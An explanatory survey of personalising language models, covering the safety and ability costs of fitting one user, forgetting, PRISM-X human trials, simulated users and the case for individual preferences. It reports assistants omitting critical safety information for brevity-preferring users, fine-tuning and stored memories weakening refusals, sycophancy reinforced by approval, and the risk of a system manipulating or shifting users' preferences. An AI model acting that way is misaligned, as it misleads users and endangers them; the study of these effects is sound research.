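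Having a model choose the essential points before it sees a user's preferences is more reliable than telling it not to leave them out. Cahyono tested both fixes on assistants whose memory described the user as anxious and fond of brevity. The user had also asked for a simple answer. When told never to leave out critical information and to admit when details were missing, the models mostly admitted omissions rather than fixing them. Gemini's unflagged omissions fell from 54% of answers to 5%, but 58% of its answers still lacked a critical point, down from 68%. In the other fix, the model listed one to three essential points before seeing the user's profile, then wrote the answer. This restored more of the missing content than the instruction did in four of the five models, but it added a step to every question.

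The remaining option is to ask the user, which takes her time. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), 76 people worked with an assistant that could ask questions while they tried to match a reference image. Training the assistant to ask better questions improved the results, but not measurably in rounds where the person gave one answer or none. The median round had three answers and lasted about seven minutes.

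Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes. If confirming takes ten seconds, and there is a 1% chance of an error that would take an hour to repair, the expected loss from not asking is 36 seconds, so the agent should ask. If the error would take a minute to repair, the expected loss is 0.6 seconds, so the agent should proceed. Liang and colleagues suggest that the software around the model should ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. This will sometimes annoy users who have said "no need to check with me".

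## What fitting one user costs on other tasks

A model can fit a user without overfitting and still get worse at other things. Suppose an adapter predicts perfectly which comments Ines will like, even on letters it wasn't trained on. It may also have made the model worse at arithmetic, or more willing to help with a dangerous request. Testing on more of her letters would reveal neither problem, because they contain no arithmetic or dangerous requests. Dong and colleagues call this loss of general ability or safety the personalisation tax.

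### Why one user's examples affect other tasks

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and each step moves the weights against the gradient of the user's loss, meaning the error on her examples. The effect on the general loss, the error on everything else, is approximately

change in general loss ≈ −(step size) × (general gradient · user gradient)

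The dot stands for a sum of products, as in PReF's reward. If the gradients point in mostly the same direction, training on the user's examples also improves the model on other tasks. If they point in opposing directions, the sum is negative and the general loss rises.

A model with two weights might have a general gradient of (1, 0) and a user gradient of (−0.5, 1). The dot product of the gradients is −0.5, so a step of size 0.1 down the user gradient raises the general loss by 0.05. It lowers the user's loss by 0.1 × (0.5² + 1²) = 0.125. The general loss rises only because the first weight changes. Changing only the second weight would still lower the user's loss by 0.1, or 80% as much, without changing the general loss.

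The formula holds only for small steps. Developers usually train a model until its general loss is near a low point, where the general gradient is close to zero, so the first steps of personal training barely raise that loss. Further out, the increase grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved.

An adapter has side effects because its correction applies to every request. *User as Engram* reports results for adapters that stored invented users' personal facts in a base model with 1.2 billion parameters. The loss on unrelated text more than tripled, and 85% of users got worse answers to questions that required reasoning about their facts. On four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at most 20% of users got worse answers. The training on the base model was heavy, at 1,500 steps per fact, and the author was promoting a rival method, so the figures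 are probably close to a worst case.

### The personalisation tax on reward models

Dong and colleagues measured the tax on reward models in the study that introduced room for personalisation. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fitted copies of it to individual users, and retested them on RewardBench. Each item in this benchmark is a pair of responses, one of which is known to be better, and a reward model passes the item by scoring that response higher. The table also includes pooled models trained on the same data.

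| Reward model | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 51-65% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| TL;DR, individual | 65% | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 63% | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| PersonalLLM, individual | 77% | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 73% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% |

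The paper's headline result is a decline of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. In the table, though, the 20-point fall for individual models is in chat. Safety fell by at most 10 points and reasoning by at most 7, and no scores fell on TL;DR.

Personalisation harms performance on other tasks more when there is more room to personalise, because a user who disagrees with the model moves it further. If the model gives probability P to the response a user chose, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the rewards with a strength of 1 − P. The strength is 0.1 when P is 90% and 0.9 when P is 10%. On TL;DR, accuracy stayed at 65% after fitting, so the model had little to learn from the individual annotators. P-SOUPS users have strong tastes that the starting model predicted no better than chance. By this reasoning, people with unusual tastes gain the most from a personal model, but their models also lose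 the most performance on other tasks.

However, fitting individuals can't be the whole cause of the losses, because the pooled models lost more. On P-SOUPS, pooled training lowered safety by 22 points and reasoning by 26, without improving predictions of the users' choices. Part of the loss therefore comes from any further training on such data, and contradictory labels seem to increase it.

Some of the decline in RewardBench scores may also reflect users' preferences rather than lost ability. Some P-SOUPS users want less informative answers, so a reward model that has correctly learned their preferences will sometimes favor the response that RewardBench labels as worse.

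A reward model only scores text, so these results don't show what a deployed assistant would do. An assistant's arithmetic depends on its own weights, and a penalty for drifting from the original model may limit how much a flawed reward changes it. But reinforcement learning can also find responses that exploit the flaw, which makes the damage worse than the test suggests. If the system uses the reward model only to choose among several drafts, as PReF can, the assistant keeps its abilities, but the system may pick a worse draft.

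Tests on language models themselves have sometimes found almost no loss on other tasks. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) used reinforcement learning to fit models to varied preferences, then retested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Qwen3-8B's score moved by at most 0.06 points, and Gemma-2B's fell by 0.35 to 0.60. But MMLU measures knowledge and reasoning, so these results don't show whether the models' refusals changed.

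### Forgetting and drift

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a model trains on something new. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared forgetting in low-rank adapters and in full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. After training on programming instructions, Llama-2-7B scored 41% on general tests with full fine-tuning and 51% with a rank-64 adapter. Forgetting depended on rank, and in mathematics a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning.

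The adapters also learned less, which might have explained why they forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both did equally well on the new task. But with some choices of learning rate and scaling, an adapter forgot more, so a small adapter does not guarantee small side effects.

How far the model's behaviour has moved is a better predictor of the loss on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use under dozens of settings, then retested it on six general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while plain fine-tuning that reached the same accuracy on the new task lowered them substantially.

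For both methods, forgetting depended on drift, which is how far the trained model's probabilities on the new task diverged from the starting model's. Drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, which the team used because they could train it to completion many times. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34-58%.

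A model drifts less under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning on examples, because reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already gives. Suppose a model writes Ines a long comment 60% of the time, a short one in its usual wording 30% of the time, and a short one in clipped wording 10% of the time. She is equally happy with either kind of short comment. Reinforcement learning that rewards short comments raises the two short kinds in proportion, to 75% and 25%. Fine-tuning on examples that all happen to be clipped raises the clipped kind to 100%. By the formula for the drift penalty, the reinforcement learning causes a drift of ln 2.5, or 0.92, and the fine-tuning a drift of ln 10, or 2.30.

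Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of its training data rather than its algorithm. For the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the starting model's predictions. Plain fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language model, SimPO, a relative of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as plain fine-tuning when its comparisons used responses from outside sources.

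This creates a dilemma for personal training. The model learned more from DITTO's demonstrations than from choices between its own drafts because the demonstrations were unlike anything it would have written, but that difference also makes it drift.

Drift may not reliably predict forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) later retested the relationship on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. More drift went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another. Each correlation is based on only six training runs, so neither result is conclusive.

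In theory, too, low drift on the user's examples does not ensure low drift elsewhere. *TMS* (2026) proves that, on a test scored from 0 to 1, the average score can change by no more than the average of √(2 × drift), where drift is measured on that test's own prompts. A drift of 0.005 on those prompts limits the change to 0.1, while a drift of 0.5 allows any change. Drift measured on Ines's letters therefore gives no such guarantee about arithmetic. Similarly, according to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty that limits drift on new data protects an old task only if the two kinds of data are close enough.

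### Harmless data and weaker safety

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, and further training can undo some of that even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both became less safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the size of the change varied by kind of harm. A likely reason for the decline is that such collections consist almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on them makes compliance more likely and does nothing to maintain refusals. One user's emails or edits usually lack examples of refusing dangerous requests too.

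The size of the effect is hard to establish. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges rate unreliably. Changing the benchmark or the judge could change whether fine-tuning appears harmful.

Personal information in the prompt can cause similar losses without any training. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Adding a user profile lowered accuracy more than adding retrieved memories did. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories of harm, assistants with harmless memories of a user complied with harmful requests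 more often than assistants with no memories. Safety fell most in systems that stored detailed episodes and least in one that stored more abstract notes.

*CASTLE* (2026) reports the opposite for students: giving models the students' profiles raised the average safety score of every model it compared. The two results are compatible if they measure different things. A profile can help a model avoid an answer that would be bad for a particular student, while a friendly history with a user can make a harmful request look innocent.

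### Training on one person over time

A personal model that keeps learning can forget earlier tasks with each update. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) trained a single adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples of each. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They stand in for a user's changing needs, and the experiment involved no real users.

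| Model | Average accuracy after one task | After two | After three | Final drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 52% | 61% | 59% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54% | 58% | 49% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 52% | 44% | 32% | 8.0 |

Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. Gemma's accuracy fell from 34% to 14% and Llama's from 44% to 24%. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models probably learned to skip the intermediate steps that had helped them get the answer right. If so, a user who rewards bare answers could unintentionally make a model worse at arithmetic in the same way.

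Across 18 checkpoints, more drift on a fixed set of reference questions was correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68). For the reversed task order alone, the correlation was only −0.29. Drift is therefore useful as a warning, but a developer can't calculate the loss in accuracy from it.

A related problem occurred with real people's data. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-0.6B on the text of web pages that 150 people had visited, one adapter per person. On a control set of four-option questions, the adapted models did no better than chance when they had to answer with a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to each option's wording, the adapted models got 70-72% right and the original model got 50%. The adapters had added knowledge, but the models could no longer use it in the requested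 format. The researchers had expected the models to lose some ability to follow instructions, because the training data was raw text with no general examples mixed in.

The most encouraging results come from a method that learns from a user's replies. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) have the model recompute the probability of each word in its response, this time with the user's next message included. If the user writes "I said YES or NO only", the extra words in the response become less probable, and training lowers their probability in future responses. Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn from a simulated user, over 500 exchanges each, without losing the earlier ones.

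The researchers tested general ability in a separate run, on 14,000 real conversations from many users. Qwen3-4B's score for following instructions rose from 81.9% to 83.2%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, barely changed. Its score on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Plain fine-tuning on the responses in the same conversations cut instruction-following to 73.2% and MMLU-Pro to 51.2%. That comparison exaggerates the method's advantage, because some of those responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The run also does not show that a model fitted to one person for months would keep its general abilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could steer such a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated replies.

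Some studies of personal training don't check whether it worsens performance on other tasks. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang et al., 2026) proposes training an adapter every night on the day's conversations. In simulated software projects, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80% of questions about past work with such an adapter, and 37% when it relied on repeatedly shortened summaries instead. The paper did not test general knowledge, general coding or refusals. It recommends that anyone deploying the method audit each adapter with standard benchmarks, which for a million users and a 1,000-question test would mean a billion answers a night.

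### Who bears the cost

When personal training changes shared weights, any loss of ability affects every user. Personalised DPO, for example, trains the language model itself along with the user vectors, so if the model gets worse at arithmetic, it gets worse even for people whose preferences had nothing to do with the change. However, a provider has to run general tests only once per update and can withhold a bad update from everybody.

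Marta's adapter can't make Tom's answers worse, because it is applied only to her requests. But she may not notice if it makes her own answers worse, because she sees no answers from the original model to compare them with. If the adapter also weakens the model's refusals, a dangerous answer could harm someone other than Marta. A provider can therefore reasonably let users give up some general ability for answers that suit them better, but it has less reason to let them give up safety.

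### Replay, penalties, merging and switching off

Replay means mixing general examples into the user's training data. In the two-weight example, adding half the general gradient to the user's gradient gives (0, 1), which does not increase the general loss and keeps 80% of the user's gain. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports replay by proving, for a simplified model, that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour when the training target includes that behaviour in the right proportion. A target built only from Marta's emails does not include the old behaviour.

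Replay preserves only the behaviors that the general examples cover, so those examples need to include refusals as well as arithmetic. A developer without access to the original training data can have the unmodified model answer general prompts and train on those answers. The drawback is extra computing for each user, which can easily exceed the computing needed to train on seven demonstrations.

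A developer can apply a drift penalty to the user's examples alone, which requires no general data but may not protect tasks unlike those examples. Applying it to general prompts as well is safer, and requires only the original model's probabilities, not correct answers. Penalising changes to the weights is a less direct way to limit drift. Dennis and colleagues describe a standard version, elastic weight consolidation, which puts the largest penalties on changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In the *RL's Razor* image experiment, a similar weighted measure of change predicted forgetting much less well than drift did.

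Merging averages the personal model's weights with the original's. With an adapter, this means multiplying the correction BA by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the general loss rises with the square of that number, and the user's loss falls along a similar curve to its lowest point at 1. Setting the number to 0.5 then adds a quarter as much general loss as the full correction and keeps three quarters of the user's gain. Real losses are less regular, but a provider can try several values without retraining. Merging different users' adapters into one model is a worse idea because their corrections interfere.

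Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly, which no other remedy does. Paula and colleagues measured drift by running the same model with and without its adapter. A provider could use the adapter for Ines's letters and switch it off for her arithmetic. Recognising which requests need the adapter is difficult, since a question about tax may call for both correct sums and her preferred style. In that case the original model can work out the answer and the adapted one can rewrite it, though this requires generating two responses. The original model can also screen every request and every finished answer for danger, so safety does not depend on what the adapter has learned.

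## Personalised and pooled models compared by real people

A fair test of how much personalisation benefits the user compares a personalised model with a pooled model trained on the same feedback, because ordinary preference training already makes answers more popular. The human trials of FSPO and PReF did not include this comparison. Kirk and colleagues included it in PRISM-X, where the people whose feedback had trained the models also judged them.

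### The four models

In 2023, PRISM's participants gave about 46 ratings each, from five or so conversations. Two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, compared four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, as Meta released it.
- The prompted model had a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions gave only facts such as age, gender and employment. Others added the participant's own statement of preferences and a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their 2023 conversations. About half the participants got an 8B model and half a 70B one.
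- The pooled model was the 8B model after DPO on everyone's choices.
- The personalised model used the same choices and personalised DPO, which gave each participant a user vector.

Each participant went through four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial, and one on their emotional wellbeing, which the training data hadn't covered. They typed an opening message, saw four unlabelled replies and picked the best. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The models' positions were random, and their labels changed every round. All four models were instructed to keep replies to around 50 words.

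### What people preferred

The table shows how often people picked each model's opening reply, then its average rating and price relative to the generic model. The fourth column controls for conversation length.

| Model | Picked first | Rating | Rating, adjusted for length | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
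| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |

Pooled training alone produced three quarters of the personalised model's advantage in ratings. Personalising added the remaining 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8, so the gain is small even at the upper end. In the full rankings, the personalised model beat the pooled one in 51% of pairs, with an interval of 49% to 53%.

Even the 1.5-point gap may be an overestimate. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had the most. An error on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points. The 1.5-point figure comes from a regression that adjusts for these errors. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 4.0 points. It falls to 0.9 points if the affected conversations are dropped, 0.7 if the affected rounds are dropped, and 0.4 if the affected participants are dropped.

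The prompted model's poor result is surprising, since most deployed assistants personalise through the prompt. Much of the shortfall seems to come from the 70B version, which people rated 6 points below the 8B version. The 8B version came within about a point of the generic model. The profiles may also have been too vague to help. The paper's example profile describes a retired man who likes factual, concise and neutral answers, which would fit many people. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

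### Length and flattery

Opening replies averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by about 1.57, so the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters should multiply their odds against the generic model by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The pooled model's observed odds ratio was 1.31, so length explains nearly all of its advantage in the opening choice. With length held constant, its odds ratio was 1.02 and the personalised model's was 1.14.

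Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining advantage as a sign that user vectors capture something beyond length. The comparison with the generic model reasonably supports this, but the evidence from the comparison with the pooled model is thin. The rating gap between the personalised and pooled models shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.7, and the two have identical odds of being ranked first after the full conversation.

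Correcting for length could also remove a real effect of personalisation, if someone likes longer answers and the model has learned to give them. People may also write more to a model they already like, in which case the preference causes the longer conversation. The opening replies avoid this second problem because all four models answered the same message.

GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Specificity means concrete content suited to the person's situation. Relationship-seeking means presenting the model as a companion, for example by claiming shared experiences. Opinionatedness means taking clear positions. For each trait, the table shows how much fine-tuning changed the score, the difference in rating associated with one extra point when the other traits and length were held constant, and the product of the two.

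| Feature | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

The products add up to about 6 of the 6.9 points that separated the two fine-tuned models from the other two. This estimate is rough because it is based on correlations. It suggests that people mostly rewarded fuller and more concrete answers, and that sycophancy and relationship-seeking contributed about a quarter of the advantage. Pooled training also raised these traits, so they result from training on people's approval in general.

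Sycophancy also built up within conversations. When a person became more agreeable, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply tended to make the person more agreeable.

Other experiments confirm that people like this behaviour in brief interactions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But people assigned to a sycophantic assistant reported less satisfaction with their real-world social lives. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested an assistant designed to discuss opinions objectively. Its users rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. A higher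 rating in PRISM-X is therefore weak evidence that a model served someone better.

### Possible reasons for the small gap

People may want similar things from short conversations. That would fit the reanalyses of PRISM by Chen, Zheng and Zhu and by Eldagla and colleagues, in which information about the person barely improved predictions. Researchers could check by having people judge the same replies again some days later, to measure directly how much personalisation could help.

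A small average could also hide large gains for a few people. If 5% of participants gained 20 points from the personalised model and everyone else gained half a point, the average would be about 1.5 points. The experiment couldn't detect this, because ratings varied by about 22 points for reasons the regression doesn't explain. With four rounds per participant, the gap between the two models for any one person has a standard error of about 15 points. Identifying the people who benefit would take many more rounds per person.

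The training data may have been too sparse. Forty-six ratings, many from the same conversation, are weak evidence of one person's taste, and these were two years old. Training on increasing amounts of each person's feedback would test this, since the gap between the personalised and pooled models should widen if data were the constraint.

The method could also be at fault. Each user vector was a mixture of ten shared components, and half the training objective didn't depend on the user. The model may have learned to make little use of the vector, as Kim and Kim found with variational preference learning. The simplest check, which PRISM-X didn't do, is to give some participants a model with someone else's vector. If they liked it as much as the model with their own, the vectors would contain nothing useful about them. Researchers could then plant a strong artificial preference in the data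 to test whether the method can learn one at all.

Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already have been adapting to people through their messages. Participants chose their own subjects and wrote in their own style. Someone who asks formally about prayer reveals a good deal about the answer they would like, and a pooled model can learn what such people tend to prefer without knowing who they are. Having participants judge replies to strangers' messages would remove those clues. If the personalised model's lead then grew, that would support this explanation.

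The 50-word limit probably narrowed the gap too. It leaves room for Ines's two blunt lines but not for Tom's patient walk through every paragraph. The 2023 responses had the same limit, so the training data contained few examples of the difference. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that PRISM's participants differed stably in how much they cared about length. The word limit and the shortage of data are therefore the most likely explanations for the narrow gap, though only a new experiment with longer answers and more feedback could confirm that.

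### Why simulated users mislead

Most research on personalisation has a language model play the user, because testing on people is slow. Kirk and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it each participant's demographic details and written statements, and asked it to rank the four models. In one version GPT-4o first read the participant's real conversations, and in the other it had its own conversations with the models.

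Averaged over all participants, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the human scores when the simulator read the real conversations, and 0.98 when it held new ones. High correlations were easy to get because there were only four models and the two fine-tuned ones were well ahead. The personalised and pooled models scored close together, and the simulator that read the real conversations ranked them in the wrong order.

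GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. It named the participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32% after holding its own conversations. Chance is 25%, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Naming the personalised model every time would have been right in roughly a third of rounds, so the 32% is no evidence that GPT-4o knew anything about the individual beyond which model was popular. A study of personalisation needs the individual judgements to be right, and correct overall rankings don't ensure this. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so a simulator can rank models correctly while misjudging most of the people it imitates.

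Some of those errors came from the order of the models in the prompt. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model listed as best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each position as best between 23% and 29% of the time. Shuffling the order removes this bias from the average, but each simulated ranking still contains it.

As a simulated user, GPT-4o agreed with the assistants far more than people did, wrote in polished prose, and repeated details from its assigned profile. It tended to choose subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users also resembled one another more than the real ones did. The models took clearer positions with simulated users than with people. A simulated user that keeps repeating its profile also gives a model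 more to adapt to than most people would.

Simulated users may overstate the benefit of personalisation. In an earlier test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o played PRISM's participants, and personalised DPO beat pooled DPO 62-66% of the time. With the real participants, the same method won only 51% of the time. The earlier test was small and used a different base model, so chance or the change of model could explain much of the difference.

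GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may simulate people better, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a test of 45 models in which even strong ones did not imitate groups of people reliably. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), frontier models received a person's demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, and predicted that person's privacy decisions only modestly well. A longer profile may not help, since *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed personas produced much the same preferences as personas with no features.

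### The grading problem

Training methods that depend on checkable answers or general rubrics do little for personalisation, because the right response depends on the user. A computer can check a proof, and a developer can write a rubric for a good summary, so models can train on millions of graded attempts at either. But only Ines can judge whether a blunt two-line reply suits her, and her judgement doesn't show what Tom wants.

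Researchers often use outside judges instead. In *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026), evaluators read a snippet of a person's history and chose which of two rewritten tweets better reflected that person. They favoured the new method 57% to 43%. Outside judges can recognise someone's slang, but they can't tell whether that person would have wanted the tweet.

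In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) show how far the judgments of newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, can differ from people's. They extracted facts about real users from old conversations, then asked three annotators which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Each annotator picked about 20% of the facts, while the models picked 40-60%. The models then wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had picked. The annotators judged 54.6% of these answers equal to or worse than a generic one. On average, answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were rated slightly better than generic ones, and those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were rated worse.

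All the model judges scored the personalised answers higher than the annotators did. Several open models gave higher scores to answers with openings like "Given your interest in machine learning...", which did not affect the annotators' scores. Models that wrote such openings more often also rewarded them more, so a developer who used one model to both write and judge answers could end up training it to mention the user's interests rather than give more useful answers. However, the annotators were not the users, and they agreed only moderately with each other. Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally be the judge.

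Asking users whether a model feels personalised doesn't work either. PRISM-X participants rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. The pooled model scored 5.5 points above the generic model despite having no information about them, while the prompted model scored 3.9 points below the generic model despite having a description of them. In 79% of rounds, people said the opening reply they liked best was also the most personalised, so the question mostly measured what they liked.

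The best available way to grade a personalised model is to have the user choose blind, on new requests, between that model and one that isn't fitted to them. This is affordable for testing a finished model. The 530 PRISM-X participants were paid £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, which comes to about £5,500 in total. But the method is far too slow for reinforcement learning, where every response needs a score.

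A single sitting also misses effects that take time to appear. *Tailored to you* (2026) is better designed to detect them. It randomly assigned people to an assistant with no memory, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that started with their survey answers. Its outcomes include whether users feel closer to the assistant, tell it more intimate things, and accept incorrect information from it.

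### Which methods people accept

At the end of PRISM-X, participants scored six ways of personalising an assistant on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The table gives the average of the three scores, out of 100.

| What the assistant learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
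| Demographics | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately supplies the information, and the other four passive. The active methods averaged 74 and the passive ones 53. People thought chat history, which assistants with memory use, was nearly as useful as ratings (71 against 74), but gave it only 58 for control.

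Participants had just spent most of an hour rating answers, and the survey used those ratings as its example, which may have made the use of ratings seem more familiar and harmless. The scores also measure what people accept in principle rather than what works. Written instructions scored highest, but the prompted models that used them did no better than those given only demographics.

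## What should adapt to the user and what should not

If Ines wants answers of two blunt lines, giving them to her harms nobody. But if she wanted to hear that the law requires her landlord to return her deposit when it doesn't, the same methods could train the model to tell her that, and fitting her preferences more closely would make the assistant worse. The case for personalising a model therefore depends on what it adapts to as well as how well it adapts.

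### The argument for individual preferences

The fullest case for training on individual rather than pooled preferences comes from Gârbacea. It rests on four premises:

1. People differ legitimately in what they want from an assistant.
2. No single reward can serve them all.
3. A model can learn one person's preferences at a bearable cost.
4. Developers can keep the resulting harms within bounds.

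If all four hold, models should learn individual preferences.

Few people would deny that Ines and Tom can both be right about what good comments are. A more serious objection to personalization is that preferences shift too much with mood and wording to train on. Gârbacea replies that tastes in communication style are fairly stable, that other preferences properly vary with the situation, and that instability is a reason for "more sophisticated modeling, not less personalization". PRISM's participants showed stable differences in how much they rewarded length, which supports the point about style. But the argument for better modelling is too broad, because it would make any failure to predict someone a reason to build a more elaborate model. The three-day study of repeated choices suggests that no model could eliminate all of these failures.

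Simple arithmetic supports the claim that one reward can't serve everybody. Suppose 60% of people share the majority taste on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and directness. Only 0.6³, or 22%, share it on all three, and with ten such matters the figure is 0.6%. Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that those conditions don't transfer directly to reward training. The Borda theorem supports the claim more directly. But combining one person's choices also involves value judgements. For example, a developer has to decide how much weight to give Marta's habits when she's hurried relative to what she wants on a calm day.

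A defender of pooled models can accept the arithmetic and still argue that the models are good enough. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and someone with a minority preference about formality may lose very little. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare their assistant with, and that overall satisfaction hides the users whom the models serve worst. In PRISM-X, people did compare personalised and pooled models, and on average the personalised model did little better. A few people may still gain a lot, but someone has to find them. Gârbacea also cites surveys in which models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, educated Westerners, but a developer could respond to that by recruiting different annotators.

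The argument that each user needs her own reward because one cannot serve everyone is stronger for matters of style than for contested moral questions. With pooled training, the majority view among a few thousand annotators may decide whether the model says assisted dying is wrong, which is hard to defend. A personalised model might give each user the answer she already favours, which is not obviously better. An assistant could instead explain the main positions to everybody. Style offers no such neutral option, because comments on a letter, for example, have to be some length.

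On cost, Gârbacea cites S-LoRA, which serves thousands of adapters from one graphics processor, and gains of 15-30% on the LaMP benchmark. Serving adapters looks affordable, but LaMP mostly tests whether a model can predict what someone wrote, not what they would like to read, and in Salemi and Zamani's experiments retrieval produced nearly all the gain. Gârbacea expects few-shot methods and well-chosen questions to keep data requirements low, but they have done so mainly with simulated users. Gârbacea also gives no estimate of the cost of checking every personalised model.

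### Whether developers can bound the harms

Checking matters because, if every user's assistant behaves differently, an auditor can't test one and learn how the rest behave. Gârbacea calls the choice between personalisation and common standards a false dichotomy, since a model can adapt its style while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety. That is the goal, but Gârbacea's argument doesn't show that a million adapters would meet it. In Cahyono's experiment, a stored preference for short answers was enough to make models leave out safety warnings.

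An auditor could test a random sample of users' assistants. If all 3,000 assistants in a sample passed, she could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 overall would fail. Testing that many is feasible for each update, but with a million users, nearly 1,000 assistants could still fail.

The risk of manipulation is a harder objection to personalization. An advertisement has to appeal to many people at once, whereas a model that knows one person's values, biases and emotional weak points could choose the argument most likely to persuade her. Gârbacea also warns that a system could gradually shift users' preferences in a profitable direction and then appear only to be serving those preferences.

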